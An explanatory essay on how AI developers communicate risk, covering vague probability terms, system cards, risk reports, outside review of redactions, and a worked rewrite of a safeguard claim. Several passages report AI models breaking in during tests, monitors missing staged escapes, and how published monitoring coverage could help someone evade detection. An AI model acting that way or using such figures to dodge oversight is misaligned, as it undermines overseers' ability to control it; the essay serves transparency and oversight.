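In 1951 Sherman Kent and his colleagues at the CIA warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Kent meant about a 65% chance, but a State Department official took the phrase to mean a much lower one. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

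The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, tries to prevent such confusion by defining its terms. "Very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%.

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers understand the terms this way. In 2009 they asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probabilities the authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, others also had the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest read versions with a numerical range beside each term. The volunteers tended to give estimates closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they had the table. Putting the numbers in the sentences brought the estimates closer to the definitions.

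Budescu and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2012 with a representative sample of Americans. People's interpretations varied with their politics and their views on climate change, but the numbers helped regardless. A 2014 study of more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages found the same pattern.

If readers treat AI developers' ratings similarly, they will tend to overestimate small risks. When a developer writes "very low" to mean one in 10,000, some readers may take it to mean several per cent. Readers who distrust AI companies may also interpret the phrase differently from readers who admire them. The experiments suggest that defining the phrase in an appendix would do little to correct this, and that developers should put the number next to the phrase.

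Developers could not simply adopt the IPCC's terms, because the lowest one, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything up to 1%. A 1% chance of catastrophe and a one in a million chance would get the same label. European drug leaflets make finer distinctions at the low end, such as "very rare" for a side effect that affects fewer than one user in 10,000.

Vague terms can also weaken the evidence behind a rating. In Anthropic's survey about replacing entry-level researchers, the lowest answer available to the 16 employees was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objected that this answer could mean anything from 0% to 50%, and suggested adding an option for less than 1%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have answered "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported that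 nobody thought the model met the threshold.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that telling people a figure was uncertain only slightly reduced their trust in the figure and its source. They ran five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some saw only a figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but trust fell mostly when it was expressed in words. The results may reassure a developer that worries an estimate with a wide range would make it look incompetent.

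This is encouraging, but estimates of AI risk are harder to present. An immigration figure might be uncertain by a few per cent, whereas experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe could differ by a factor of 100. An AI company also has a commercial interest in what readers conclude. There seems to be no comparable experiment on developers' risk ratings, and researchers who study AI risk management have often focused on other problems. Ziosi and colleagues, for example, left communication and reporting out of their survey of open problems to keep its scope manageable.

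### What each kind of document leaves out

Researchers usually know their method well but know little about who will use it. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, and in 2021 it replaced the requirement with a checklist. Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues analysed 300 of the 2020 statements and found that they varied in how specifically they described consequences. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues, who collected the 2020 statements, concluded that authors needed clearer guidance and better incentives. Without these, an author can satisfy a reviewer with a statement that applies to most useful methods, such as that bad actors might misuse the work.

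A model card is a short document that describes a model, its intended uses and its limits. In a 2024 paper, Weixin Liang and colleagues analyzed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. Someone judging the remaining risk would most need the sections on limitations and evaluation.

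Large developers publish long system cards that also cover safeguards, often by comparing a model with earlier ones. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the model refused malicious requests for coding and computer use "at rates comparable to recent Claude models". Such comparisons help a customer who is replacing an older model, but small changes can accumulate over several models. If each new model answered 10% more harmful requests than the last and still counted as comparable, the eighth successor would answer more than twice as many as the original.

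Outside audits of these documents mostly check whether a company has disclosed something, so a company could score well and still be wrong about its risks. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores developers on 100 items in its transparency index, and the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The center's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic a point for disclosing how it gets its training data, based on a passage that lists general sources such as public web pages and paid contractors.

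Company risk reports cover more than one model and also assess safeguards. Anthropic's February report covers both the risk its models add to the risk from other developers and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. But risk reports become outdated quickly. The August report was a month out of date when published, and it assessed current models but did not forecast the risk from later ones. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of these reports, but had not done so for the August one.

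Incident disclosures often describe what happened in more detail than how often it happens. After Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published a letter dated 10 August complaining that the company had not released the relevant logs. In a follow-up letter, the office listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including which models, dates and types of test the 141,006 reviewed runs covered, whether anyone had warned the company, and how close a model had come to obtaining funds. Without the models and dates, readers can't tell whether break-ins are becoming more common.

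Some of these gaps result from early disclosure, but a company that waits until it can answer every question leaves other laboratories exposed to the same mistake. On 31 August Anthropic said it was still analysing the break-ins in depth. An early disclosure is most useful if it lists the open questions and gives a date for answering them.

### Redaction and the outside reader

Outsiders need details to check a claim, but some of those details would help an attacker. Suppose a laboratory reports that its monitor missed three of 60 staged escapes. Readers can use that figure to judge the monitor, while an attacker learns little from it. A description of the three missed escapes would help the attacker much more. A laboratory can usually publish the number of tests, their date, who ran them and the miss rate without revealing how to evade the monitor.

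Other details inform readers but also help people evade the safeguard. Publishing the share of an agent's actions that a laboratory monitors lets readers judge the coverage, but it also lets a dishonest employee estimate the chance of getting caught. Future models might also learn the figure if the report ends up in their training data. METR's 2025 review ends with a "canary", a distinctive string that developers can search for to keep a document out of training data.

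Anthropic and METR have tried a compromise in which the reviewer reads the full text and comments publicly on what the company removed. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. METR then considered four questions:

- What kind of information had Anthropic removed, and how much?
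- Were its stated reasons correct?
- Did the cuts strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's?
- Did any of the missing text matter to METR's disagreements with the report?

METR found the cuts relatively small and justified on balance. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, so readers knew the rest of the text was complete. METR's agreement depended partly on removed information about how much more capable the newer models were, so it asked Anthropic to summarise that information. The final report therefore described what Anthropic had shared with METR on this point.

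The exchange also improved the report. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on what the models wrote in their reasoning. METR asked for details, which someone who had seen only the published text would have had little reason to do. Anthropic then investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined five cuts to the report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR compared these labels with the text and made small corrections. It noted that one of the four cuts contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. It also thought that Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside.

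A reviewer can check only what the developer shares. Anthropic told METR in private correspondence that its test of secret tasks had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than the report stated. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the other experiments. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the information it gave only in private correspondence. In the 2025 review, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into its models, and it had interviewed only one employee.

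Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of METR's review of the section on automated research. It did not use the veto or remove anything from the review. But a favourable review is weaker evidence when the company could have blocked a critical one. METR wants Anthropic to be able to redact future reviews but not block them.

The August 2026 report had no such review, so the only published comment on the incident Anthropic withheld came from the company's own model, Claude. Claude's review argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. An outside reviewer could have told readers whether the incident affected the rating without describing the incident itself.

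### False reassurance and empty caveats

A report can falsely reassure readers if its claims are broader than its evidence, even when every test result is correct. Anthropic published its risk update on Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and corrected it three days later. The corrected version made clear that red-teamers had tested one key component of a monitoring system, not the whole system. It also made clear that some statements about risk applied only to problems similar to those already found in Mythos Preview, not to all future alignment risks. Anthropic listed these changes at the front of the document, so readers who had relied on the first version could see what to reconsider.

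Selecting what to report can have the same effect. Claude's review of the August report described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports", which a reader would not have learned from the rating alone. According to The Next Web, Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair and said some would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time.

A caveat can also be too general to be useful. "No safeguard is perfect" is true of every safeguard, so it doesn't help a reader decide whether to use a particular system or what to watch for. It does protect the author, who can point to the warning after an accident. "Our red team worked only in English" is much more useful, because a reader with Spanish-speaking users learns that the red team didn't test the safeguard in Spanish.

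Readers can test a caveat by asking whether it would be equally true of a competitor's system. They can also ask what evidence would make the author change the conclusion. Anthropic admitted that Opus 4.6 sometimes misbehaved, but METR complained that the company had not given even a rough idea of what kind or frequency of misbehaviour would be incompatible with its conclusions about the model's goals.

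Experiments by van der Bles and colleagues suggest that giving a numerical range reduces trust only slightly, though authors may prefer general caveats because specific ones seem more damaging.

### Rewriting a vague claim

Suppose a research institute gives 40 approved biologists a model that refuses fewer questions than the public version, and writes: "Our safeguards significantly limit misuse." With invented figures, a full statement might read:

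> Our classifier makes it harder for an approved user, or someone who steals an approved user's login, to get detailed help with making a known biological weapon. Between 5 and 16 October 2026, ten outside testers with no special training in attacking AI systems prepared 200 harmful requests. The model answered 120 of them (60%) with the classifier off and six (3%) with it on. For similar requests, the true rate with the classifier on is probably between 1% and 6%. We did not test expert attackers, languages other than English, theft of the model's weights, or harm the model might cause on its own. We do not know how much the six answers add to what a user could find elsewhere. The institute's director of safety, who does not manage this project, accepted the remaining risk on 2 November 2026 for three months and up to 40 users. We will suspend access and reassess the risk if somebody publishes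 a working attack, we confirm any misuse, or the model answers more than ten of the 200 requests in a monthly retest. Any new version of the model will need new tests.

The revised claim gives readers something to disagree with, which the original did not. A reader who expects thieves to be experts can object that the institute did not test the most dangerous people. Another might accept the test but think the limit of ten answers is too high. A colleague who joins in December can see that the approval ends in early February and covers only 40 people.

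The institute compared the research model with and without the classifier, so the fall from 60% to 3% measures only what the classifier adds. It doesn't show that the research model is as safe as the public version, which refuses more questions to begin with. The 3% is also not the chance of a biological attack, which depends on how many people try and how often they succeed.

Most of the statement would be of little use to an attacker, who would learn that about 3% of requests got through but not which ones. The sentence about languages is the exception, because it points to an untested weakness. The institute could test other languages before publishing. If it had no time, it could give that detail only to an outside reviewer, who would tell readers that the institute had withheld one limitation and say whether it was serious enough to change the conclusion.

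An abstract or press release has no room for all of this, but the institute could write: "In October 2026 tests by non-specialists, our classifier cut the share of harmful biology requests that the model answered from 60% to 3%." That is 23 words instead of five, but a journalist who shortened it would probably keep the two numbers.
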